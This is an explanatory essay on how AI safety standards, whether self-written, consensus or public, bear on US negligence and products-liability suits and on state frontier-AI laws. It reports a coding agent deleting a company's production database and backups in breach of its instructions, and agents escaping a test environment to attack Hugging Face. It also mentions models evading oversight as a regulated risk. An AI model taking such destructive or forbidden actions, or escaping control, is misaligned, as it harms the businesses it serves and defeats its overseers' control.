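# Public–private standard-setting for AI safety and its effect on tort liability

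## Who writes AI safety standards, and why does it matter in a lawsuit?

A safety standard is a written statement of what a developer must do, or what a system must achieve, to count as acceptably safe. Developers, international standards bodies and government agencies, among others, write these standards for AI. Tort liability is the duty, apart from any contract, to pay damages to someone harmed by one's conduct or product. Safety standards become relevant to tort liability when an AI system causes harm and its developer tells a court that it followed the accepted standard.

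The United States and the European Union are still debating how much it should matter in a lawsuit who wrote an AI safety standard. Under a self-certified standard, a developer or its industry writes the text, and the developer declares that it has complied. The main alternative is public–private standard-setting, in which a public body sets or approves the standards, or licenses private bodies to do so, and developers follow them.

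### A deleted database as a lawsuit

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands.) The agent was part of the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held both the live data and the backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

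An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours, and TechRound reported that rental staff could not match arriving customers with their bookings. According to PC Gamer, the incident ended well because Railway intervened.

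Suppose the records had been lost for good and PocketOS had sued the model's developer for negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The developer would answer that it followed the accepted safety standard for AI companies and produce an auditor's certificate to prove it. This hypothetical suit shows where a standard can and cannot help a defendant.

PocketOS would have to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Duty is probably the easiest. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably endanger, with or without a contract. One of the paper's hypotheticals closely resembles this case: a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. The paper suggests that the developer could plausibly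 be liable, since the developer could arguably have foreseen the danger even though it did not predict or intend the hacking.

Causation is harder to prove because several companies were involved. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, Railway accepted the deletion command, and PocketOS had its backups on the deleted volume, so each could blame the others. Harm may also be difficult to establish, because courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and it is not settled whether lost data counts as damaged property. PocketOS could argue that it does, but a rental firm that only lost a day's business would have a weaker case.

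The remaining question is whether the developer breached the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires. The certificate is relevant to this question.

### What a precaution costs and what it saves

The best-known way of thinking about breach comes from a case about a barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C* sank off Pier 51 in New York's North River with a cargo of flour, after breaking loose with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if

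*B* < *P* × *L*

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented.

Some invented figures show how this would work for PocketOS. Suppose an agent makes an irreversible deletion nobody asked for once in every million sessions, and the average loss is $300,000. The expected loss is then 30 cents a session. Suppose also that a forced confirmation step before any deletion would stop all of these errors. Leaving it out is negligent if it costs 5 cents a session in engineering and users' time, but reasonable if it costs 50 cents. If the step would stop only half of the errors, its cost should be compared with the 15 cents of expected loss it prevents.

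Hardly anyone has figures on how often an AI model makes a given mistake in use. The developer may not, and a jury certainly doesn't. Lawyers therefore look for substitutes, and a written standard is attractive because it records somebody's earlier judgement about which precautions are worth taking. Its value as evidence depends on whose judgement it was and what they knew. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, point out that custom gets much of its weight in court from the experience a trade has built up. AI standards have been written unusually early, before there was much experience to draw on.

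### When care is not the question

PocketOS might also sue under products liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. This claim focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. Lawyers recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, a concept that fits software poorly because every copy is the same. A warning defect is a failure to warn of a danger that a better design could not reasonably have removed. PocketOS would most naturally claim the third kind, a design defect. Depending on the state, it would argue that the agent was less safe than a consumer would expect, that its risks outweighed its usefulness, or that a reasonable alternative design (such as the same agent with a hard block on deletions) would have avoided the loss.

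A certificate about how the developer runs its safety programme is less relevant to this claim, since a carefully run company can still sell a defective product. It is least relevant under true strict liability, where the defendant is liable even if it took all reasonable care. Courts apply that rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are slow to add new activities to the list.

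Whether an AI system is a "product" remains unsettled. In 2024 the same authors thought the most common answer for software was no, unless it came inside a physical object. That answer has looked less secure since May 2025, when a federal district court let key claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit over a companion chatbot and a teenage user. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, so the case produced no appellate ruling on the point.

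### The argument in real suits

Arguments about standards have already appeared in litigation over AI agents, which is only months old. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, rests on public nuisance and unfair competition, so the four elements of negligence will not decide the case. But it also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so a company's own written rules can end up as evidence against it.

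OpenAI's spokesman responded publicly that the state had singled the company out when other major AI firms had faced similar challenges (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). This was a press statement, not a legal defence, but it resembles an appeal to industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade usually do. Courts admit custom as evidence of reasonable care but do not treat it as decisive. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups challenge the trade as a whole by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. If the usual practice is itself the problem, showing that other firms follow it is a weak answer.

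Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, also bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer without that defense has more reason to argue that it took care, and a standard is the obvious evidence to cite. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an earlier suit over the same attack in which the plaintiff relies on this section. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

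### Writing, approving and checking

A developer that says "we followed the accepted standard" is relying on three pieces of work. Someone wrote the standard, someone with the authority to do so accepted it as good enough, and someone examined this particular developer and concluded that it complied.

Writing a standard, approving it, and checking products against it are separate jobs that different people can do. Adobe wrote the PDF file format and published it in 1993. In 2007 it submitted the format to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members had approved it by January 2008. A buyer can't tell from either fact whether a given piece of software handles PDFs correctly. This rarely matters with PDFs, since a badly rendered one doesn't hurt anyone, but it matters a good deal with AI safety, because a word like "certified" describes only the checking and leaves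 people to guess who wrote and approved the standard.

The table shows the usual division of labour. A licensed certifier is a private body that a government has authorised to check whether developers meet a standard.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The developer | The developer's managers or board | The developer, sometimes with an evaluator it hires |
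| Industry consensus standard | A committee of experts at a standards body | The standards body's members | The developer itself, or an auditor it pays |
| Licensed certifier | Usually the certifier, sometimes with industry | The government body that grants the licence | The certifier |
| Standard approved or written by a public body | The public body, or a private standards body working for it | The public body | Depends on the law: the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator |

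With a company framework, one firm can do all three jobs, and outsiders may have little information to judge it by. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain in *Catastrophic Liability* that verifying frontier AI is left largely to the companies and the evaluators they hire. With a licensed certifier, the government evaluates the certifier, which in turn evaluates the developer. Even when a public body writes the standard, it may not check whether companies comply, as is the case with the best-known American AI standard.

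### The standards that exist now

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on how an organisation should find and manage the risks of its AI systems, and no inspector checks whether companies follow it. Kierans and colleagues argue that it may still carry legal weight, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and can look to such a framework to decide what that is.

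ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, comes from ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the internal policies and processes a company uses to govern its AI work. Unlike the NIST framework, it is designed for certification. Private auditors, rather than ISO, issue the certificates, and the companies they audit pay them.

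The leading developers also publish their own frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they promise once a model reaches a given level of capability. Some laws now require the largest developers to have one. These frameworks most directly address the risks that worry people most about advanced AI, but they are also the easiest to change, because a company can revise its own without anyone else's consent. Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts and regulators have so far adopted few of the formal AI standards.

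Both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are process standards, which describe how an organisation should manage its work. An outcome standard sets a result that the product must achieve, and anyone with the right equipment can test for it. US rules for bicycle helmets, for example, set minimum performance criteria that a helmet either meets or fails. Some standards only classify products. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, the judge let Tesla cite SAE J3016, an engineering society's classification of driving automation, to show that its system was "level 2" and needed a driver's constant supervision. But a classification contains no safety threshold, and the jury ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

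In the PocketOS suit, the developer's certificate would most likely be for a process standard. It would be good evidence that the developer had a procedure for spotting risks such as unwanted deletions, but it would not show how often the model makes them. Proving compliance would require documents, audit trails and expert opinions about whether the safety programme was serious, and Hurwitz and Lu expect such disputes to look like corporate-governance litigation.

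An outcome standard, such as no more than one unrequested deletion in 100,000 trial tasks, would give the court a firmer benchmark. But people would first have to agree on the tasks, and much of today's AI testing appears in developers' own reports rather than in mature consensus standards. A model that passes a deletion test may still leak passwords. Process standards cover more risks but are easier to meet.

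So PocketOS's lawyers and the developer's could spend weeks on the certificate without agreeing on what it proves. Two questions underlie their dispute. Should the developer, its industry, a licensed private body or the state set the standard? And should meeting it count in court as one piece of evidence among many, as a complete defence, or as something in between?

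## What does following a standard do for a defendant today?

In most American courts, a developer may tell the jury that it followed a recognised safety standard, but the jury may still find it negligent. Breaking a standard can hurt a defendant more than following one helps, especially if the standard is a public law. Nearly all the exceptions exist because a legislature or regulator chose to protect companies that comply.

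American tort law is mostly judge-made state law, so its details vary from state to state. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, publishes summaries of it called Restatements. Courts don't have to follow them, but judges cite them so often that their wording is a good guide to the usual rule.

### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Two barges sank, and their owner sued the tugs for failing to take shelter. Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit on appeal, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), is still the standard case on industry custom.

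A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had put in at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in too if he had heard one like it. He heard no forecast because the radios on both tugs were out of order. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor supervised the sets, which Hand called "partly a toy".

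Hand concluded that the tugs should have had working radios, though the owner could fairly reply that only one tug line equipped its boats with them. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it could keep a slow, heavy tow out of a storm.

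In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand found "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and some did not, and he was content to say that the careful ones were right. That holding is narrower than the one people tend to remember, in which the court overruled an industry's custom. Hand didn't need his remark about lagging industries to reach his result, although later courts have applied it in areas ranging from construction safety to software design.

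The narrower holding may be more useful against AI developers, because a young industry rarely has one settled practice. If two makers of coding agents force a confirmation before every deletion and three do not, PocketOS can point to those two instead of proving that the whole industry is careless. The damages in the tugboat case could help the developer, however. The barges were leaky and their pumps failed, so each tug had to pay only half the loss of its barge. A company that kept its backups on the same volume as its live data might have its damages reduced in a similar way.

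Industry custom can still help or hurt a defendant. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), New York's highest court let a jury consider the widespread use of shatterproof glass in shower doors when deciding whether a defendant had been careful. Hurwitz and Lu describe custom as setting a minimum for what a company is expected to know, since it can hardly deny knowing about a precaution that its competitors take.

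Medicine is the main exception. A doctor who did what competent doctors ordinarily do has usually met the standard of care, because the profession's practice defines it. AI developers would like the same rule, but Hurwitz and Lu doubt they will get it, partly because AI engineers, unlike doctors, do not belong to a licensed profession that can discipline its members.

### Breaking a safety law

Custom and private standards are only evidence of what reasonable care requires, but breaking a safety law can be enough to prove a lack of it. The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). One night in August 1915, a car rounding a bend near Tarrytown hit a buggy and killed the man driving it. His widow sued the motorist for crossing the centre of the road. The motorist answered that the buggy had no lights, which state law required after dark.

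The trial judge told the jurors they could weigh the missing lights as they saw fit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that this gave them too much freedom. Driving without the lights and without an excuse was "negligence in itself", and jurors had "no dispensing power" to relax a duty the legislature had imposed. Lawyers call this rule negligence per se.

Under the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the rule applies only if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that happened and the victim belongs to the group it meant to protect. A violation may be excused if, for example, the defendant took reasonable care to comply or had no way of knowing the facts that made the statute apply. New York's courts have also excused people who broke a safety rule because obeying it would have been more dangerous.

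Even an unexcused violation establishes only breach. Cardozo warned against confusing negligence with causation. Someone who drives without lights is not liable unless the missing lights contributed to the crash. If a developer skipped a legally required test, the plaintiff would still need to show that the test would have made a difference.

*Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York Court of Appeals decision, limits the rule further. A woman became paralysed after nine treatments from a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. She won $10,000 after the trial judge told the jury that the missing licence was some evidence of negligence. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. The majority reasoned that the licensing law existed to protect patients from unskilled treatment, but that a licence "confers no additional skill upon the practitioner", so she had to prove that the treatment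 itself was careless or unskilled. Judge Crane dissented, arguing that the legislature had banned unlicensed practice to prevent this kind of injury.

Suppose a law required every AI developer to hold a safety certificate, and one released a model without it. On the majority's reasoning, PocketOS would still have to show what was wrong with the model or with how the developer built it. A law requiring a confirmation step before irreversible deletions would be much closer to the law on buggy lights. Hurwitz and Lu find the same distinction in later cases, where judges readily adopt concrete rules of conduct as the standard of care but treat broad duties, such as an employer's general duty to keep a safe workplace, as background. Writing today's process standards into law might therefore help plaintiffs less than the legislature expected.

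### Obeying the law is the minimum

Breaking a safety law usually proves a lack of care, but obeying it does not prove care, because the law sets only a minimum. Even if the buggy had carried lights, its driver could still have been negligent for driving on the wrong side of the road. Section 288C of the second *Restatement of Torts* sets out this rule about compliance, and section 16 of the third keeps it.

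A developer can comply with a law and still be negligent because legislators write a rule in advance for everybody, while a jury considers one accident. In a case like PocketOS's, a developer might have complied with a law requiring coding agents to log every destructive command. The log would help people work out what had happened, but it would not stop a deletion, so leaving out the 5-cent confirmation step from the earlier example would still be negligent.

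Defendants keep trying to avoid this rule. In *Walter Family Grain Growers v. Foremost Pump* (2022), a Washington appeals court rejected the idea that "the standard of care is set by applicable regulations". The court treated compliance as relevant but not decisive.

Compliance helps most when a plaintiff asks for punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish conduct worse than ordinary carelessness. It is hard to call a company reckless when it did what the recognised standards required. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a federal judge in Georgia threw out a punitive claim over a forklift that met both federal workplace rules and a private consensus standard. A company may lose this protection if it knew about a remaining danger and kept quiet. Punitive awards can be very large, so a developer might reasonably want a certificate for this purpose alone.

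### Evidence the jury may never hear

In a products liability case, the plaintiff can sometimes keep the defendant's standard out of the trial altogether.

The usual rule for product defects resembles the one for negligence. Under section 4 of the Institute's separate Restatement on products liability, which covers claims about designs, instructions and warnings, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. The jury may also consider compliance, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". According to the law-review article *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, critics of the tort system had urged courts and legislatures to give compliance more weight, but the drafters of the Restatement declined to do so.

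Section 4 applies only to statutes and administrative regulations. An ISO certificate is neither, so a developer would have to offer it as ordinary evidence. States disagree about whether a jury in a design-defect case should hear such evidence.

California admits evidence of industry custom for a limited purpose. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the state's supreme court held that this evidence can help a jury decide whether an alternative design was feasible and how much it would have cost. A manufacturer can't use the evidence to argue that it should not be liable because it was careful.

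In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a manufacturer in a strict liability case may not use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that its design passes the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness. "Compliance evidence does not prove any characteristic of the product", the court explained. Such evidence draws the jury's attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to what a standards body would have thought, which are irrelevant in strict liability.

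The Pennsylvania argument is strong against a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describes the company rather than the agent, but it seems weaker against an outcome standard. A result showing that an agent made one unrequested deletion in 100,000 trial tasks describes the product, and a jury weighing risk against usefulness would want to know it. But the Pennsylvania rule doesn't distinguish process standards from outcome standards, or public standards from private ones, so a developer that followed a government-written standard would be no better off there than one that followed its trade association's.

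The choice of court may also matter. In *Covell v. Bell Sports* (2011), a federal appeals court relied on the Federal Rules of Evidence to admit evidence that a bicycle helmet met the government's minimum performance criteria. The type of defect matters too. Standards have little bearing on manufacturing defects. They come up often in warning cases, though they may do little to resolve them. In *Anderson v. Hedstrom* (1999), the two sides cited competing standards for the design of warnings, and the judge left the dispute for trial.

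### When federal law displaces the claim

A defendant can avoid all of these arguments if federal law displaces, or "preempts," the state tort claim. Congress can preempt state claims expressly. Courts can also infer preemption where a company could not obey federal and state law at once, where the claim would frustrate a federal objective, or where federal regulation leaves no room for state law.

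Heavy regulation alone does not bar tort claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court declined to find that federal regulation of medical devices broadly preempted tort claims over them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that Congress had expressly barred certain claims about the safety or effectiveness of devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved through its premarket approval process. The deciding factor seems to have been that a public body had examined and approved the particular device before sale, under a statute that displaced state claims.

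Close public oversight is not enough to protect a defendant from tort claims if Congress has not clearly barred them. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a claim that a drug's warnings were inadequate. The FDA regulates drug labels, but the Supreme Court refused to infer from this that Congress wanted to bar such claims.

A defendant can also win by showing that federal law preempts the claim, as Honda did in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). A federal vehicle safety standard had deliberately left carmakers a choice of designs, and the plaintiff argued that Honda should have chosen differently. The plaintiff was in effect asking a state court to take away an option that the regulator had left open. The Supreme Court held that the claim was preempted, and worried about "too many different safety-standard cooks". *Geier* is unusual even among vehicle cases. Under federal law, compliance with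 a vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Kagan v. Harley-Davidson* (2008), a federal court in Pennsylvania cited that principle when it treated compliance as relevant but not enough to defeat the claim.

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no comparable defense, because no federal agency approves such models before release. Neither NIST's voluntary framework nor a private auditor's certificate is a federal decision that could preempt a tort claim. A future scheme could change this, but *Wyeth* suggests that the scheme would have to address tort claims explicitly.

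Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many scholars regard negligence per se, the regulatory compliance defence and preemption as a muddle with no coherent theory. Geistfeld blames a mistaken focus on each statute's purpose. That focus causes trouble because a legislature that requires one precaution may have considered and rejected others, or may never have thought about them, and the text of the statute often doesn't show which.

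### A survey of 107 cases

The doctrine does not settle how judges use standards in practice. Hurwitz and Lu tried to find out by searching Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", and for the names of standards bodies in cases about product design. They then reviewed the results by hand and kept the 107 that discussed standards substantively.

They sorted the cases by the legal claim, what the standard was supposed to prove, who wrote it, whom it addressed, and whether it existed when the accident happened. They also looked at how expert witnesses used the standard and whether a statute or preemption gave it an effect beyond that of evidence. Their main finding is that compliance is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is rarely enough by itself.

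Many of the disputes were about what a particular standard could prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court would not accept an engineering standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry generally knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. AI companies change their products constantly, so they should expect both arguments. If the developer in the PocketOS suit added a confirmation step a month after the deletion, PocketOS would want to use that change to show the jury that the step had been feasible.

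Courts rejected other standards because they were written for someone other than the defendant. Several courts refused to apply federal workplace rules to manufacturers, since those rules bind employers. In one Ohio case over a hammer, the court excluded a standard on safe use because jurors might have thought the injured user had a legal duty to follow it.

The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Hurwitz and Lu say that it isn't comprehensive, can't support statistical analysis, and mixes states with different rules. They don't report how many of the 107 cases fell into each category, so "almost never" is a judgement rather than a measured rate. Their sample contains only reported decisions, so it omits most settlements and any plaintiff who decided not to sue after seeing the defendant's certificate. An opinion holding that the jury may hear about a standard usually doesn't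 show how much weight the jury gave it. Most of the examples involve physical equipment such as ladders, forklifts and power lines, so they offer only weak support for conclusions about software.

The way they wrote it is also a problem. They gave their notes, case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT, had it look for further patterns and draft the survey and the part on AI, and then revised the result. They disclose this, along with the prompts in which they asked the model whether it was making things up, but some errors remain. They present "collective and cumulative learning" as a quotation from the tugboat opinion, but the Second Circuit never used the phrase. One footnote combines two of the surveyed cases, from Pennsylvania and New York, into one Michigan decision. Anyone relying on a particular case should look it up.

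The main finding is probably still right, because it matches the Restatements and a century of earlier decisions. The survey is most useful as a catalogue of the ways standards come up in court.

### Does it matter who wrote the standard?

Unless a statute provides otherwise, following a public standard seems to give a developer only slightly more protection than following a private one. Public adoption mostly changes the consequences of violating the standard.

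| Kind of standard | If the defendant broke it | If the defendant followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statute or regulation | Often proves breach by itself, or makes the product defective | Evidence of care; more than that only if a statute or preemption provides it |
| Consensus standard from a body such as ISO | Evidence of breach or defect | Evidence of care, where the court admits it |
| Company's own policy | Evidence of breach, especially if the departure increased the risk | Evidence of care, but not decisive |
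| Industry custom | Evidence of breach | Evidence of care, though the whole trade may have lagged |

In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a maritime negligence suit against a power company, the federal court treated an industry electrical code and the company's internal standards as relevant but not binding. The company had also violated a condition of an Army Corps of Engineers permit, which supported a finding of negligence per se.

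How far courts trust a private standard depends partly on how it was written. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal judge in Georgia cited ISO's development process as a reason to trust its standards, though the judge would not tell the jury that violating one was automatically a breach. A Wisconsin court was more skeptical in *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), where there was evidence that the committee behind a "consensus" standard did not represent a broad cross-section of interests. An AI standard written mainly by employees of the leading developers would be open to the same challenge.

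A company's internal policies can be used against it in court. Massachusetts's highest court has accepted a company's departure from its own safety practice as evidence of negligence where the departure increased the risk. But publishing a policy does not necessarily create a new legal duty, because courts usually look for evidence that someone relied on the promise or that the promise made the danger worse. A developer's safety framework may therefore give a plaintiff evidence against the developer but not a separate claim.

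Hurwitz and Lu suggest that juries may find government-linked standards more persuasive than purely private ones. That is plausible, but their survey did not measure it. Statutes in some states go further and presume that a product is not defective, or that its maker is not liable, if the product met certain government standards. These statutes are exceptions to the judge-made rule.

Under current rules, an AI developer concerned only with lawsuits would prefer that a safety standard stay private. Compliance with a private standard is some evidence of care, and a breach is some evidence of carelessness. If a legislature adopts the same text as law, a breach may be enough to establish carelessness, while compliance helps the developer about as much as it did before.

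One response would be to give good private standards more weight, at least where no public standard exists. The case is strongest for technologies that a jury can't easily assess, such as self-driving cars. Engineers from several companies may know much more than a regulator about what can go wrong, and a partial shield from liability would give manufacturers a reason to commit to standards that they might otherwise praise and ignore. But somebody would have to decide whether a company that met three standards out of five deserved the shield, and how a jury could tell whether it had met them. The industry would also be writing part of its own defence, which Hand refused to allow.

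### How this is likely to work for AI

The early AI cases fit the older pattern. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked the judge before trial to exclude the SAE J3016 classification as unfairly prejudicial, but the judge found no undue prejudice. That ruling decided only what evidence the jury could hear, and Tesla still lost. After the verdict, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer said the name "Autopilot" had misled people about a system that fell far short of driving the car.

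The same classification can help plaintiffs. In a separate class action over Tesla's marketing, part of the dispute is whether the company's statements implied a higher level of automation than its cars had. A developer that cites a standard to explain its system's limits should therefore ensure that its advertising is consistent with those limits.

Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to treat AI standards for some time as evidence, not as rules that decide cases. They compare this with the reception of X-rays. Doctors objected that juries would give the pictures too much weight, but courts were admitting them by 1897, two years after the first medical demonstration. Courts later developed safeguards such as expert explanation. AI standards may likewise reach juries mainly through expert witnesses, who need a recognised benchmark for competent development. Opposing experts will probably cite different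 benchmarks. Where no standard fits, they will argue about whether a general cybersecurity or software standard is close enough.

This forecast is believable mainly because it requires no change in the law. It could prove wrong if legislatures attach stronger consequences to compliance, or if judges faced with very technical evidence start treating a well-known certificate as good enough. Hurwitz and Lu recognise both possibilities.

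In a case like PocketOS's, much of the argument may be about which company the standard applied to. The certificate in that imagined suit covers only the company that trained the model. If the missing precaution was a confirmation step that Cursor or Railway should have added, the certificate proves little about either company.

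## What do schemes based on the industry's own standards look like?

California requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety standard, which no official has to approve. New York will require much the same from January 2027. Neither state protects developers from lawsuits in return. In 2026 an Illinois senator introduced a bill that would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published a safety plan and followed it until release.

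### The framework laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". Most of the bill's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

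Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten topics. It must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it heavily in-house. It must also describe its internal governance, its response to safety incidents, and its security for unreleased models, and address the risk that a model it uses internally will get around its oversight. Finally, it must explain how it uses outside assessors, when it updates the framework, and how it takes account of national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

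All this concerns only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A deleted car-rental database falls far below this threshold, so a framework that covered only the legal minimum would contain little relevant to the loss in the PocketOS suit.

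The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* borrows most of this. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, though some differences remain.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
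|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty for departing from the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
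| Who can seek that penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

### Who decides whether a framework is good enough?

In both states, developers mostly set their own standards. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to publish a "compliant document", so leaving out a topic would be risky. But neither law defines an unacceptable level of danger or requires every developer to run a particular test. A company could apparently set a threshold that its rivals considered reckless and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it. It is unclear how much detail a description must include to count as one.

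New York's wording gives officials slightly more leeway, and the new office can make rules to implement the Act. The Act specifically mentions extra reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers submit their frameworks, but not a power to reject a framework because its safeguards are too weak.

Outside checking is also largely up to the developer. A California developer must describe its approach to using third parties, and its report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it may report that none were. The law so far relies more on trust than on verification, although three experts who had advised the state said it moved towards "trust but verify" in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

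A company that departs from its framework faces the penalties in the table. For a California company just above the revenue threshold, a single maximum penalty would be 0.2% of annual revenue. A company can also change its commitments, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although both laws excuse a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

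Officials may struggle to discover violations from outside a company. California therefore protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation, and lets a court award them attorney's fees if they win a retaliation suit. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. A plaintiff could ask a court to order the company to hand over that text.

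Neither law changes existing tort claims, so a plaintiff can still use a company's framework as evidence, as they could any other company policy. New York's law also provides that a violation does not give private citizens a new right to sue.

Since the law now requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, a victim of a catastrophe might argue that a developer that departed from its framework violated a safety statute and was therefore negligent per se. A judge might answer that the legislature only required developers to follow their frameworks and never adopted the frameworks' contents. The argument is untested, but it gives cautious companies a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

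### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can draw on the work of the Frontier Model Forum when they write their frameworks. The Forum is a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes reports and briefs on questions such as how to set capability thresholds, how to test for biological and cyber risks, and what a safety framework should contain. It also gives member companies a way to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

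Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act names the Forum. But a developer that has to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" will probably turn to the Forum's publications, since the companies that would have to agree on those practices fund the Forum. The Forum issues guidance and does not license or certify developers.

In court, this guidance would probably help plaintiffs at least as much as defendants, because it shows what a member company should have known, as industry custom does. If the company cited the guidance in its defence, the plaintiff could object that the Forum is unrepresentative, like the "consensus" committee in the Wisconsin case, because people harmed by AI have no vote there.

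### A liability shield for a self-written plan

Illinois SB 3444 would have given self-written standards much more legal force. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents about the model.

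The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A critical harm occurs when a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

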